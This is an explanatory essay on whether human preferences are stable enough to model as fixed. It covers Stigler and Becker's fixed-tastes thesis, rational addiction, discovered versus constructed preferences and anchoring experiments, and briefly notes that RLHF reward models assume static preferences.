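# Are preferences stable enough to model as fixed? How what people and AI systems want changes with the behaviour they meet

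## What it means to treat preferences as fixed

A preference is an agent's ranking of one option above another. The agent may be a person, a household, a firm or a piece of software, and the options may be anything it could choose between or merely compare, such as two jobs or two answers from a chatbot. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists use preferences to explain choices. Many also judge outcomes by preferences, counting an outcome as better when it gives people more of what they rank highly. Both uses usually rest on the assumption that preferences are fixed, meaning that the agent's ranking stays the same throughout the period under study, whatever happens. Over a whole life this is plainly false, since few adults want what they wanted at six. It is harder to say how often the assumption fails over the weeks, months and years that economists and engineers model, and what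 goes wrong when it does.

### Preferences, valuations and utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. It is subjective because it belongs to some agent, unlike the claim that one thing simply is better than another. It is comparative because it involves liking one thing more than another, such as tea more than coffee, rather than just liking tea. Choices depend on beliefs and constraints as well as preferences, so someone who prefers the train to the bus may still take the bus because the trains are on strike or because she wrongly believes that they are.

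A valuation expresses an agent's preferences in money, as the most the agent would pay for something or the least the agent would accept to give it up. If a concert ticket is worth 30 pounds to someone, she prefers paying 25 pounds for the ticket to staying at home, but prefers staying at home to paying 35 pounds. A valuation therefore sums up many rankings of combinations of a good and some money, and it depends on how much money the agent has to begin with.

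A utility function gives every option a number, so that the agent prefers A to B exactly when u(A) is greater than u(B). Such a function exists only if the agent can compare every pair of options and its rankings never run in a circle. In the simplest version, only the order of the numbers matters, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 describe the same preferences as scores of 300, 20 and 1. Earlier economists had used "utility" to mean a quantity of pleasure. Around 1900, Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody could measure such a quantity, and economists came to treat the ranking as basic and the number as a way of writing it down. Later theorists used choices between lotteries to record how strong a preference is. In their version, the utility of an uncertain prospect is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

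### Why something has to stay constant

Suppose a government plans to double the tax on cigarettes and wants to know how many people will stop smoking. An economist infers from what smokers bought at earlier prices how they rank cigarettes against other things, then uses that ranking to predict what they will buy at the new price. The ranking helps only if it still holds when the price changes. If it may have changed in any direction since the earlier purchases, those purchases are no guide to future ones.

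In *Accounting for Changing Tastes*, a survey of how economists handle unstable preferences, Jacobs (2016) reports two classic defences of treating preferences as fixed. Milton Friedman argued for a division of labour in which psychologists study where wants come from and economists study what follows from them. Robert Michael and Gary Becker argued that no social science had a developed theory of how preferences form, so an economist who let preferences change could explain any observation by saying that tastes had changed, and would learn nothing from doing so.

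Economists also need a fixed standard to judge outcomes. They normally measure welfare by utility, and Zizzo points out in *Endogenous Preferences* that a policy that changes the utility function also changes the measure they would use to assess it. If a new tram line turns people who hated trams into people who love them, the line is a loss by their original preferences and a gain by their new ones.

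### Two uses of the assumption

Markets are the older case. If a seller would accept no less than 40 pounds for a bicycle and a buyer would pay up to 60, any price in between leaves both better off by their own rankings, and their gains add up to 20 pounds. Market designers extend this reasoning to many people and many goods. They ask which allocation gives the largest total value, and which rules of trading or bidding would produce it. They take people's valuations as given. People may conceal their valuations, and much of the theory concerns how to get them to reveal them, but the standard model assumes that trading itself does not change what people want.

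The newer case is the training of AI systems on human judgements. Engineers turn to reinforcement learning from human feedback when they want good behaviour and cannot write down a formula for it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish: there is no correct answer to which is better, but a reader can still pick one. The classic recipe starts from a language model that engineers have already trained to follow instructions. People then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. From these comparisons the engineers fit a reward model, which reads a response and returns a single score. In the usual formula, the probability that a person picks response A over response B is

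1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

where r is the score. Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of one point means about 73 per cent, and a lead of two points about 88 per cent. Fitting the model means finding scores that make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Finally the language model writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers now combine this with other methods, among them training on problems such as mathematics where a program can check the answer. It remains the main way of teaching a model the things that only a person's judgement can settle, such as tone.

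The score r is effectively a utility function. Developers may collect new comparisons and repeat the process, but within each round they keep the scoring fixed while the algorithm optimises for it. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning developed around rewards that its designers assumed were stable, whereas human preferences "constantly drift throughout their experiences". The drift can start during data collection, since a person who labels many examples in a row may change standards along the way, yet the fitting procedure treats each judgement as independent of the last. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, observe that existing techniques for making AI systems act on people's preferences generally model those preferences with a single, static reward function, an unchanging formula for scoring outcomes.

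### A piano through the wall

In this invented example, a neighbour who plays the piano moves in next to a tenant. In January the tenant would pay up to 20 pounds a month for the practising to stop. They make no deal, and the practising continues. By July, after months of hearing it, the tenant would pay only 5 pounds a month.

The tenant's preferences may have changed, but there are three other possible explanations in which the ranking stays the same.

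The tenant may have less to spend. Suppose the rent went up in April. Every pound now has more urgent uses, so the tenant can spare only 5 pounds for quiet. The rent and the tenant's remaining budget have changed, but the tenant would still rank full descriptions of a month, including the money left at the end, in the same order. If this is the explanation, the tenant should also be willing to pay less for other comforts than before.

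A change in beliefs could also explain the whole fall in the tenant's valuation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who buys fluoride toothpaste because she thinks fluoride prevents cavities. If she stops believing this, she may well stop buying the toothpaste, though she wants healthy teeth as much as ever. Now suppose that in January the tenant thought the neighbour was equally likely to play past midnight or to finish by nine. Preventing the playing would be worth 35 pounds a month in the first case and 5 in the second, so the tenant valued it at the average, 20. By July the tenant knows that the playing ends by nine, and the valuation is 5. The whole fall comes from information, since a tenant who had known the neighbour's hours in January would have said 5 then.

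A change in the agent's condition, such as hunger, tiredness or skill, is harder to classify. In the piano case, the tenant may have got used to the sound, so that it no longer disturbs their sleep or concentration. They dislike disturbance as much as before but suffer less of it. Whether this counts as a change of preference is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds it plausible to treat bodily influences, such as the effect of blood sugar on eating, as visceral preferences, which would tie bodily changes closely to changes of preference. Carroll and colleagues lean the other way, since someone who turns down breakfast just after eating it has hardly changed their opinion of breakfast. They concede, though, that current methods of learning rewards cannot separate people's condition from their preferences. A reward model fitted to what people click or choose reflects their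 hunger, moods and mistakes as well as their preferences.

The remaining possibility is that the ranking itself has changed. The tenant has the same income, knows the same facts and hears the piano as clearly as in January, but minds it less or has even come to like it. If habituation was the cause, a few months in a silent flat might bring back the old valuation, but it may not return if the tenant now ranks an evening with music closer to an evening without.

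### Three things "stable" can mean

People who ask whether preferences are stable are often asking different questions.

One sense of stability is that a person makes the same choices at different times. It is the easiest to observe and the least informative. Suppose a tenant could move to a quieter but otherwise identical flat for an extra 25 pounds a month. The tenant stays in January, when quiet is worth 20 pounds a month to them, and again in July, when it is worth 5. The choice is the same both times, although the value the tenant places on quiet has fallen by three quarters.

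Preferences can also be stable in the sense that people keep their order relative to one another. If three tenants value quiet at 20, 12 and 8 pounds in January and at 10, 6 and 4 pounds in July, their order is unchanged and the correlation between the two sets of figures is 1. A psychologist studying whether sensitivity to noise is a lasting trait would call this complete stability. But every value has halved, which matters to a landlord who set a soundproofing charge using the January figures.

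Economic theory mostly requires that the same underlying function lie behind a person's choices, even when the choices differ. Jacobs gives the example of a consumer whose willingness to trade winter boots for ice cream changes between January and July, although prices and her income stay the same. Nobody would conclude that her character had changed. But researchers cannot observe the underlying function, and can only infer it from choices by assuming that the choices follow it consistently. Jacobs therefore argues that stability and rationality can only be tested together. If the tenant names 20 pounds in the morning and 5 in the afternoon, the preference may have changed, or the tenant may have answered one of the questions carelessly, and the two figures alone are not enough to tell which.

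### One change, two descriptions

The example of boots and ice cream also shows how a model can keep preferences fixed despite nearly any evidence that they change. A ranking of the goods alone reverses with the season, but a single ranking of pairs of a good and a season covers the whole year, because it counts ice cream in July and ice cream in January as different options.

The piano example can be treated the same way. We can say that the tenant had one utility function in January, under which quiet was worth 20 pounds a month, and has a different one in July, under which it is worth 5. Or we can say that the tenant has had a single function all along, v(m), which gives the value of quiet after m months of hearing the piano, with v(0) = 20 and v(6) = 5. The two descriptions fit the observations equally well. Jacobs concludes that whether preferences are stable is, strictly speaking, "a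 matter of definition", because an economist who sees behaviour change can either posit a new utility function or look for something else that changed at the same time and add it to the old one. If the economist finds nothing suitable, they can posit an unobservable factor, as George Stigler and Becker did with accumulated human capital. Jacobs quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who doubted that this gained much. Saying that listening to music changes how well music relaxes a person is close to saying that listening changes the person's taste for music.

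Michael and Becker's criticism that changing preferences are arbitrary also applies to fixed preferences if the modeller can add variables at will. An added variable is useful when it comes with a rule that could turn out wrong, such as "The value of quiet falls by 2.50 pounds with each month of exposure and recovers after a silent summer." Saying "Something about the tenant must have changed" provides no such rule, whether the change is attributed to preferences or to an added variable.

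Redescription also leaves two practical problems unsolved. The first is that the months of exposure to the piano, unlike the season in the ice cream example, depend on what the neighbour does, and so on any rule or payment that affects the neighbour. Economists call preferences endogenous when the process they are modelling partly produces them, and moving the change from the ranking into an extra variable does not remove that dependence. The second problem is whose valuation to use. Carroll and colleagues find that putting the person's changing state into a single reward function does not settle this. Under the function v, quiet is worth 20 pounds to the tenant in January and 5 in July. Someone who has to decide in January whether the piano should stop for the year must still choose between those figures or find a way to combine them. The most natural reading of the single function scores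 each moment by the preferences held at that moment, but this is only one of several possible answers, and it can be disputed.

There are three ways to explain why the tenant's figure fell from 20 to 5. If preferences are fixed, the tenant ranked quiet, comfort and money the same way throughout, and the fall came from constraints, beliefs or some other variable. If preferences are constructed, the tenant had no stored figure in either month and put one together each time the question came up. If preferences and behaviour co-evolve, living with the piano changed what the tenant wants, which then changes what the tenant does, how the neighbour responds, and what each of them wants next.

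## The case for treating preferences as fixed

George Stigler and Gary Becker thought economists far too often settled for "tastes changed" as an explanation, as one could for a tenant whose price for quiet has fallen from 20 pounds to 5. The title of Stigler and Becker (1977), *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, is a Latin maxim meaning that there is no arguing about tastes. People usually take this to mean that an argument is over once it comes down to a difference in tastes. Stigler and Becker took it to mean that nobody argues about tastes, just as nobody argues about the Rocky Mountains, because both will still be there next year and are the same for everyone.

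Most models need to assume only that tastes are stable over time, not that they also hardly differ between people. Stigler and Becker used both claims to support a rule of method. They wanted economists to keep looking for differences in prices or incomes, including implicit prices, because explaining behaviour by tastes leaves the problem to whoever studies tastes. They conceded that they could not prove their thesis directly. They asked readers to judge the two approaches by which explained more, and chose four cases that seemed to contradict their thesis: addiction, habit, advertising and fashion.

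### How listening makes music cheaper

Their first example came from Alfred Marshall, who had remarked that the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. To explain this without a change of taste, Stigler and Becker used a theory that treats the household as a small factory. People do not want hours beside a radio for their own sake. They combine goods, time and skill to produce the things they do want. In the music model, the listener's utility is

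U(M, Z),

where M is the amount of music appreciation and Z stands for everything else the listener enjoys. The function U never changes. The listener makes M out of hours of listening and music capital, a stock of training and skill, and each hour yields more appreciation when the stock is larger. The stock depends on education and on past appreciation, so listening today adds to skill tomorrow. Stigler and Becker called a stock of this kind consumption capital.

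Appreciation isn't sold, but it has an implicit price, which is the value of the time needed to make one more unit. As capital grows, a unit takes less time to make, so its price falls. The listener then consumes more appreciation for the same reason she would buy more apples if their price fell.

In an invented case, an hour of the listener's time is worth 10 pounds, and appreciation equals hours multiplied by capital. She starts with capital of 1 and listens for one hour a week, so she gets one unit of appreciation a week at a price of 10 pounds. A year of listening raises her capital to 2. An hour now yields two units, so each unit costs 5 pounds.

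How long she now listens depends on the elasticity of her demand, which is how strongly the amount she wants responds to the price. With an elasticity of 2, halving the price multiplies the amount by 2² = 4. Four units at two an hour take two hours, so her listening time doubles. With an elasticity of 0.5, halving the price multiplies the amount by 2^0.5, about 1.4, and her listening time falls to about 0.7 of an hour. In general, if her capital is S and her elasticity is e, she listens for S^(e−1) hours. Someone who saw only the hours would conclude that she had come to love music in the first case and tired of it in the second. But in both cases she gets more appreciation than before and ranks it against other things as she always did.

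The full model adds a term for the future return on listening. Listening today builds skill for later, which lowers its effective price today. The return is large for the young, who have many years to use the skill, and shrinks towards zero at the end of life. Stigler and Becker inferred that young people would spend extra hours listening as an investment, and that music might look more addictive in youth than in old age.

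They explained their other cases in the same way. An advertisement, true or false, makes buyers believe that each unit of the product gives them more of what they want, such as prestige. Prestige then seems cheaper, so they buy more of the product without wanting prestige any more than before. Older people adapt less than the young to a permanent change in their surroundings because their skills suit the old conditions and they have fewer years to profit from new ones. The tenant with the piano next door wants rest. Months of practice at ignoring the piano make rest easier to get, so silence from the neighbour is worth less to the tenant.

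### Harmful addiction and the smoker who looks ahead

Stigler and Becker also applied their model to harmful addictions, in which past use reduces capital instead of building it. A heroin user wants euphoria, and needs more heroin to produce it as capital falls. Suppose a dose costs 10 pounds and capital falls from 1 to 0.5, raising the price of a unit of euphoria from 10 to 20 pounds. With an elasticity of 0.5, the user reduces euphoria to about 0.7 units, but each unit now takes two doses, so use rises from one dose to about 1.4. With an elasticity of 2, use would fall to half a dose. Heroin use therefore grows with exposure only when demand for euphoria is inelastic. Stigler and Becker concluded that insensitivity to price produces the addiction, contrary to the usual view that addiction makes users insensitive to price. They added that a tax on a harmfully addictive good mostly takes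 money from addicts and does little to reduce their use.

*A Theory of Rational Addiction* (Becker and Murphy, 1988) developed this sketch into a full theory. It put the stock of past consumption, S, directly into the utility function u(y, c, S), where c is current consumption of the addictive good and y is everything else. Consuming the good adds to S, and a fraction δ of S wears off each period. The consumer knows this and plans a lifetime of consumption, discounting the future at a rate σ. "Rational" refers only to this consistent planning, so a rational addict may care very little about the future.

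Becker and Murphy count a person as potentially addicted to a good if consuming more of it now raises the person's later consumption. In the simplest version of the model, this happens when

(σ + 2δ) × a > b,

where a is how much a larger stock adds to the benefit of one more unit now, and b is how quickly the harm from each addition to the stock grows. A high σ makes the condition easier to meet, so people who discount the future heavily are more prone to harmful addictions. If the effect is strong enough, there is an unstable level of consumption that acts as a watershed. A smoker just above it smokes more and more, and a smoker just below it drifts towards giving up. Becker and Murphy used this to explain why few people smoke only a little, why people end strong addictions abruptly, and how a stressful event such as a divorce can start a lasting habit.

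Stigler and Becker wrote in 1977 that neither discounting of the future nor differences in taste had helped explain any significant behaviour. The later theory of addiction abandons part of that position, because the discount rate helps determine who becomes addicted and may differ between people. It still treats each person's own utility function as fixed.

There is good evidence that smokers look ahead. Gruber and Koszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, used monthly data on cigarette consumption around state tax increases that had passed but not yet taken effect. Smokers responded before the tax rose, as people would if they knew that smoking now makes it harder to cut down later.

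A more common test checks whether consumption in one period is linked to consumption in the periods before and after it. In *An empirical analysis of milk addiction*, Auld and Grootendorst applied this test to aggregate data and got results suggesting that people are rationally addicted to milk, eggs and oranges. The test tends to give a positive result for any good whose consumption changes slowly. Economists have since proposed a version without this fault, but most of the earlier confirmations came from the original test.

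Smokers' attempts to quit are also hard to reconcile with the theory. Gruber reports in *The New Economics of Smoking* that eight in ten American smokers say they want to quit. More than 80 per cent try in a typical year, according to one study he cites, and 54 per cent of serious attempts fail within a week. Gruber and Koszegi therefore changed one assumption of the model by making smokers time-inconsistent. *A Theory of Government Regulation of Addictive Bads* (Gruber and Koszegi, 2002) describes such people as discounting more steeply between now and the next period than between later periods. A smoker like this sincerely plans to quit next week but, when next week comes, prefers to wait another week. The revised model still predicts a response to announced taxes, so the tax evidence shows that smokers look ahead, but not that their ranking of smoking and quitting stays the same as the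 day for quitting approaches.

### Preferences that people have to discover

Stigler and Becker assume that consumers act competently on their preferences from the start. Charles Plott, an experimental economist, defended stable preferences without that assumption. In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), he proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have coherent underlying preferences but may not know which choice best satisfies them in an unfamiliar situation. With practice, feedback and enough at stake, they find out, and their choices become stable. Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, notes that this leaves psychology to explain departures from rational choice. On this view, the tenant's true price for quiet may have been 5 pounds all along, and the 20 pounds in January a mistake due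 to inexperience.

Practice seems to make choices more coherent. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, showed 308 people in Britain and Germany 15 menus of lotteries, five times each, with no feedback. By the end, 57.5 per cent were choosing as if from a single strict ranking of the lotteries. About 40 per cent also satisfied expected utility theory, the standard rule of averaging utilities by probability. Both shares had nearly doubled since the start, though most people still departed from expected utility theory. The growing consistency does not show whether people were discovering a ranking they already had or settling on one and sticking to it.

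Defenders of the hypothesis can also always explain away awkward results by saying that the subjects needed more practice or better incentives. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (2001) tried to rule out this explanation in *Discovered preferences and the experimental evidence of violations of expected utility theory*. They worked out what would distort an experiment if the hypothesis were true, and argued for a design in which each person faces just one distinct choice task for real. Tests with this design still found the familiar violations of the independence axiom, a central part of expected utility theory. Under that axiom, someone who prefers a sure 30 pounds to an 80 per cent chance of 45 should also prefer a 25 per cent chance of 30 to a 20 per cent chance of 45, because the second pair divides both chances by four. Many people instead choose the sure 30 pounds in the first pair and the 20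 per cent chance of 45 in the second. Sugden adds that in other experiments such violations often persisted after repeated, paid experience, sometimes in markets.

Daniel Kahneman objected to Plott's method as well as his conclusion. He argued that Plott kept the rational model wherever it worked and brought in psychology only where it failed. Kahneman compared this with the study of vision. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a cue to distance, and the same cue helps them judge correctly in clear air. A theory that took accurate sight for granted and explained only the illusions would miss how seeing works. Consistent choices also need an explanation, and coherent underlying preferences are only one candidate.

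### Could any evidence count against it?

If an economist may always add a stock of capital that nobody has measured, it is hard to see what could refute the claim that preferences are fixed. Suppose the music lover spends more hours listening. Growing capital with an elasticity of 2 would explain this, and so would shrinking capital with an elasticity of 0.5. If she had spent fewer hours, the economist could swap the elasticities. An economist who can choose both the change in capital and the elasticity after seeing the data can fit almost any record of listening.

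Stigler and Becker's partial answer was to estimate the elasticity separately, using people's responses to changes in costs. If a lasting 1 per cent rise in the value of time cuts listening by about 2 per cent, the elasticity is about 2, and any increase in listening hours with exposure has to come from growing capital. A researcher could then test the listeners' skill, perhaps by asking them to pick out a theme when it returns in another key. The model would be wrong if listening had risen without an increase in skill.

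But only that model would be wrong, and a defender could replace musical skill with some other stock, such as friendships with other concert-goers. Evidence can refute particular models such as Becker and Murphy's, since smokers might have ignored the announced taxes. But no behaviour could refute the general claim that some fixed function lies behind all behaviour. Stigler and Becker half admitted this when they called their hypothesis trivial because it amounted to advice that economists apply standard economic logic as widely as they could.

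The better defence of the assumption is that it is useful as a working rule. Plott defended rational choice theory in general this way in *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets*, writing that direct tests can reject the theory but economists retain it because no alternative accomplishes as much. Stigler and Becker similarly complained that changing tastes bring "endless degrees of freedom", whereas an explanation by prices has to respect the rule that people buy less of something when it costs more. Their complaint is a good reason to look for a hidden price before concluding that tastes have changed. Looking for one led them to ask whether heroin users take more because each dose does less, a question they would not have reached if they had simply said that users developed a taste for it. The complaint is a much weaker reason to believe that tastes do not change, and Stigler and Becker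 said that they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart.

The argument from usefulness also depends on what the alternatives can do, and they have improved since 1977. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (2009), by the philosopher Richard Bradley, compares three models that allow progressively more to change. In the first, preferences change only because the agent receives information. The second also lets the agent's prior beliefs change, meaning the background probabilities that the agent brings to new information. The third lets fundamental desires change as well. Becker's thesis in effect assumes that economists will never need the third model. Bradley objected that the changes in belief economists would have to invent to keep tastes constant may be just as arbitrary as the changes in taste they replace, and no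 better supported by evidence.

A model of changing preferences can also have rules. Dietrich and List, in *A model of non-informational preference change* (2011), describe each option by its position on many dimensions, only some of which matter to the agent at a given time. Preferences change when different dimensions come to matter. A tenant who used to compare flats by rent and amount of noise might start to consider whether the noise is pleasant, and rank the flats differently without learning anything new about them. The model still requires the tenant to rank two flats equally if they differ only in ways the tenant ignores. Michael and Becker's complaint about the lack of such theories is weaker once economists can choose between disciplined models of fixed and changing preferences.

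### One standard of welfare or two

A forecaster may not need to know whether exposure changed a person's tastes or a hidden price, as long as both explanations give the same predictions, but the difference matters when judging whether the person is better off.

Suppose that free lessons raise the music lover's capital from 1 to 2, and that she goes from one hour of listening a week to two. On Stigler and Becker's description she has clearly gained, because she could have had her old unit of appreciation in half an hour and saved time worth 5 pounds, but chose something she liked even better. Now suppose instead that the lessons taught her nothing and only made her want music more. She still goes from one hour to two. By her new ranking the second hour is well spent, but by her old one she should have spent it on something else. We cannot tell from her hours alone which description is right,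 and whether the lessons did her any good depends on which one is.

How economists model addiction affects the tax they recommend. Stigler and Becker concluded that a heroin user who accurately foresaw the consequences is better off than if someone had prevented the use. Gruber and Koszegi explain that, in the rational addiction model, the government's only role is to correct the costs that smokers impose on other people. If smokers are time-inconsistent, they also impose costs on themselves that their own plans would have avoided. In the 2000 version of *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, Gruber and Koszegi estimated that taking these costs into account raises the best tax by at least a dollar a pack. Both models predict that smokers look ahead, so evidence that they do cannot show which tax is right.

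Keeping a single utility function gives economists a single standard, but someone still has to defend that standard. Frank Knight, a Chicago economist of an earlier generation, thought that people's existing desires could not supply it. As *Knight on Authority and Leadership* (2020) recounts, he denied that people are born with fully formed and stable tastes. He called people "restless" creatures who want to become better, however they define that. He understood why economists hold tastes constant, but argued that if life consisted only of satisfying given desires, ethics would have nothing to add to economics. In 1934 he told the economist Lionel Robbins that he was inclined to reverse the old maxim that there is no disputing about tastes, and say that only value judgements can be discussed.

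The smoker who wants to quit is the sort of person Knight had in mind. Becker and Murphy can describe her as planning to run down a harmful stock, and Gruber and Koszegi can describe her as trying to restrain her later self. She may also want to lose her taste for cigarettes because she thinks her preferences would be better without it. An economist could keep her utility function fixed by adding "not wanting to smoke" to the things that give her utility, but that would concede much of Knight's point, since her tastes would then be among the things she was choosing.

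## The case that preferences are built when asked for

Becker thought people act on a settled ranking, and Plott thought they may need practice to discover theirs, but both assumed the ranking exists before anyone asks about it. Since about 1970, a number of psychologists have argued that for many decisions no such ranking exists. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* introduces their position with a story about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them," which is how these psychologists see many preferences.

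If people construct their preferences when asked, the tenant with the piano next door based the price they gave for quiet in January on whatever came to mind at the time, such as the previous night's practising or the cost of earplugs. A different question might have produced a different figure.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, psychologists at the Oregon Research Institute, looked for two questions about the same options that would produce opposite rankings. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used pairs of bets like this one:

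- a safe bet, with a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1
- a long shot, with a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2

The two bets are worth almost the same on average (0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1 = 3.95 and 0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2 = 3.94). People first chose which bet they would rather play. Later they saw each bet alone and priced it, usually by stating the least they would accept to sell it.

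Suppose someone asks $3.80 for the safe bet and $6 for the long shot. If her prices reflect her ranking, she values each bet exactly as much as its price. She prefers $6 to $3.80, so she must prefer the long shot. If she still chose the safe bet, her choice is a preference reversal.

Lichtenstein and Slovic ran three experiments. The percentages below follow from their counts of choices and prices.

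| Experiment | People | Price and stakes | Chose the safe bet, then priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, then priced the safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173 | selling price, imaginary bets | 83% | 6% |
| 2 | 66 | buying price, imaginary bets | 51% | 27% |
| 3 | 14 | selling price, bets played for money | 56% | 11% |

Carelessness alone would not produce this pattern. If people had one ranking and sometimes misreported it, they would make errors in both directions, and Lichtenstein and Slovic found no error rates that could reproduce their figures. Indifference does not explain the pattern either, because people in the first experiment also rated how strongly they preferred the bet they chose, and their ratings were as high when they later reversed as when they did not.

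The more likely cause is that people use different methods for the two tasks. To price a bet, they start from the prize, which is already in dollars, and adjust downwards for the odds and the possible loss. They adjust too little, which hardly affects the price of a 99 per cent chance of $4 but greatly inflates the price of a 33 per cent chance of $16. In the first experiment, people asked on average $3.56 more for the long shots than those bets were worth. When people choose between two bets, they have no such starting point, and they give more weight to the odds and losses. The second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this account. Larger prizes raised people's prices for the long shots but didn't affect their choices, and larger losses affected only their choices.

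Such inconsistency can cost money. One student in the third experiment chose a 35 in 36 chance of 400 points over an 11 in 36 chance of 1,600 points all three times. Lichtenstein and Slovic's interview record shows that his final prices were 400 points for the first bet and 550 for the second. An experimenter could sell him the second bet for 550, let him swap it for the first, and buy the first back for 400. He would be 150 points poorer without having played either bet, and the experimenter could start again. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed eleven people whose prices had contradicted their choices. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after hearing how the scheme worked. The other two insisted that all their answers were what they really felt.

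In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment with casino patrons in Las Vegas and found the same effect as in students. For one pair of bets, Slovic reports, 87 per cent of those who chose the safe bet priced the long shot higher. In 1979 Plott, who later defended the view that preferences are discovered, set out with David Grether to discredit the result as it applied to economics. They listed thirteen possible flaws, including that the experimenters were psychologists, and designed their own experiments to remove them, but the reversals persisted.

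An economist could still say that choices reveal the true ranking and prices measure it poorly. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman tested part of this in 1990 by having people choose between each bet and a sum of cash that lay between their prices for the two bets. Someone who asks $6 for the long shot but chooses $5 over it has overpriced it. Only about 10 per cent of the reversals came from circular choices. The rest came from disagreement between pricing and choosing, and overpricing of the long shot accounted for nearly two thirds of all reversals.

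People's choices were therefore mostly consistent with one another, but they do not necessarily show people's true ranking, because choosing has distortions of its own. Slovic describes a problem in which people compared two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but at a higher cost per life saved. When asked to choose, 67 per cent picked the programme that saved more lives. Other people saw the same programmes with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4 per cent would have picked the programme that saved more lives. People who choose seem to look for a good reason, such as saving more lives, whereas filling in a number forces people to trade lives against money. Neither question was a trick, and the answers do not show which task measured what people really wanted.

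### Arbitrary prices that look orderly

Preference reversals show that two methods of asking can give conflicting answers. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec tried to show that even a single method can produce figures that reflect little underlying preference. They presented 55 business students with six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student said whether they would buy each product at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, an identification number unrelated to the products. They then stated the most they would pay. A random draw decided which answer would determine a real sale, so nobody gained by misstating their price.

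The 20 per cent of students with the highest digits offered $56 on average for the keyboard, and the 20 per cent with the lowest offered $16. Psychologists call such a starting number an anchor. The students seemed not to know how much they wanted each item, but they did seem to know which they wanted more. More than 95 per cent valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one.

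Shoppers may not know how much they will enjoy a wine, so the next experiments used an experience that people could sample first. Ariely and colleagues played an unpleasant high-pitched sound to 132 people, then asked most of them whether they would hear it again for a set payment, which was 10 cents for some and 50 cents for others. Everyone then named the least they would accept to hear it for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. Those first asked about 50 cents wanted about 60 cents on average, and those first asked about 10 cents wanted about 40. Both groups asked for more when the sound lasted longer, and the ratios between their prices for different durations were the same in both groups. The gap between the groups did not close over nine rounds.

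Ariely and colleagues argue that people's first answer is largely arbitrary and that they then make later answers fit it. On this account, the prices could rise sensibly with duration even if people had no settled dislike of noise. When people met three anchors in turn, each with a different sound, the first still influenced the third price more than the most recent one did. The effect also appeared without money, in an experiment where people traded minutes of noise against drinking a mixture of vinegar and a sports drink. Those whose first question mentioned three minutes of noise would put up with 162 seconds on average to avoid the drink, against 82 seconds for those whose question mentioned one minute.

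Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec went further in a later paper, *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, reporting that people sometimes cannot tell whether an experience is good or bad even after sampling it.

### How well the anchoring results have held up

Other researchers have had trouble repeating the results for prices. Collins, in *Replicating anchoring effects*, quotes an attempt by Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis, who found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (2014) used new evidence on anchoring to argue that first findings in general deserve caution. In Amsterdam, 316 students rolled a ten-sided die twice to produce a price, said whether they would sell a bottle of wine for it, and then named their lowest selling price. The fifth of students with the highest rolls asked for only 7 per cent more than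 the fifth with the lowest, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the social security experiment, the top fifth had offered more than three times as much for the ordinary wine as the bottom fifth.

Anchoring is well established. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) contrasts its reliable effect on classic estimation tasks with its inconsistent effect on preferences. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, found a large average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations, which remained large after a correction for the tendency of positive findings to be published more often. But the effect was smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number or when people had money at stake.

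Those exceptions matter because they describe the social security experiment. If a shopkeeper suggests a price of $50, a buyer may reasonably infer that the goods are worth about that much. Her valuation then rises because her beliefs have changed, and her preferences may still be fixed, as Becker assumed. An anchor can show that the valuation had no firm basis only if it plainly carries no information, and the evidence is weakest for anchors of that kind. Ariely and colleagues showed that a meaningless number can change valuations a great deal, but later work suggests that it often does not.

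### Six measures of the same taste for risk

There is also evidence for construction that does not involve anchors. Economists often treat willingness to take risks as a basic feature of a person, and have devised many tasks to measure it. Researchers in Basel and Berlin gave 1,507 people six of these tasks in a single day, with real money at stake. In one, people pumped up a balloon on a screen and earned more with each pump, but lost their earnings on that balloon if it burst. In another, they turned over cards for money until they stopped or hit a losing card. In the other four, they made various choices between lotteries.

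Everyone counted as risk averse on the balloon task, taking less risk than a person who maximises average winnings. On the card task, 79 per cent of the same people counted as risk seeking. The order of people from boldest to most cautious also barely matched across tasks, with correlations between any two tasks ranging from 0.06 to 0.34, where 1 would mean identical order. When the researchers fitted models of decision-making to three of the tasks, the same model best accounted for a person's choices in all three for only 17 per cent of people.

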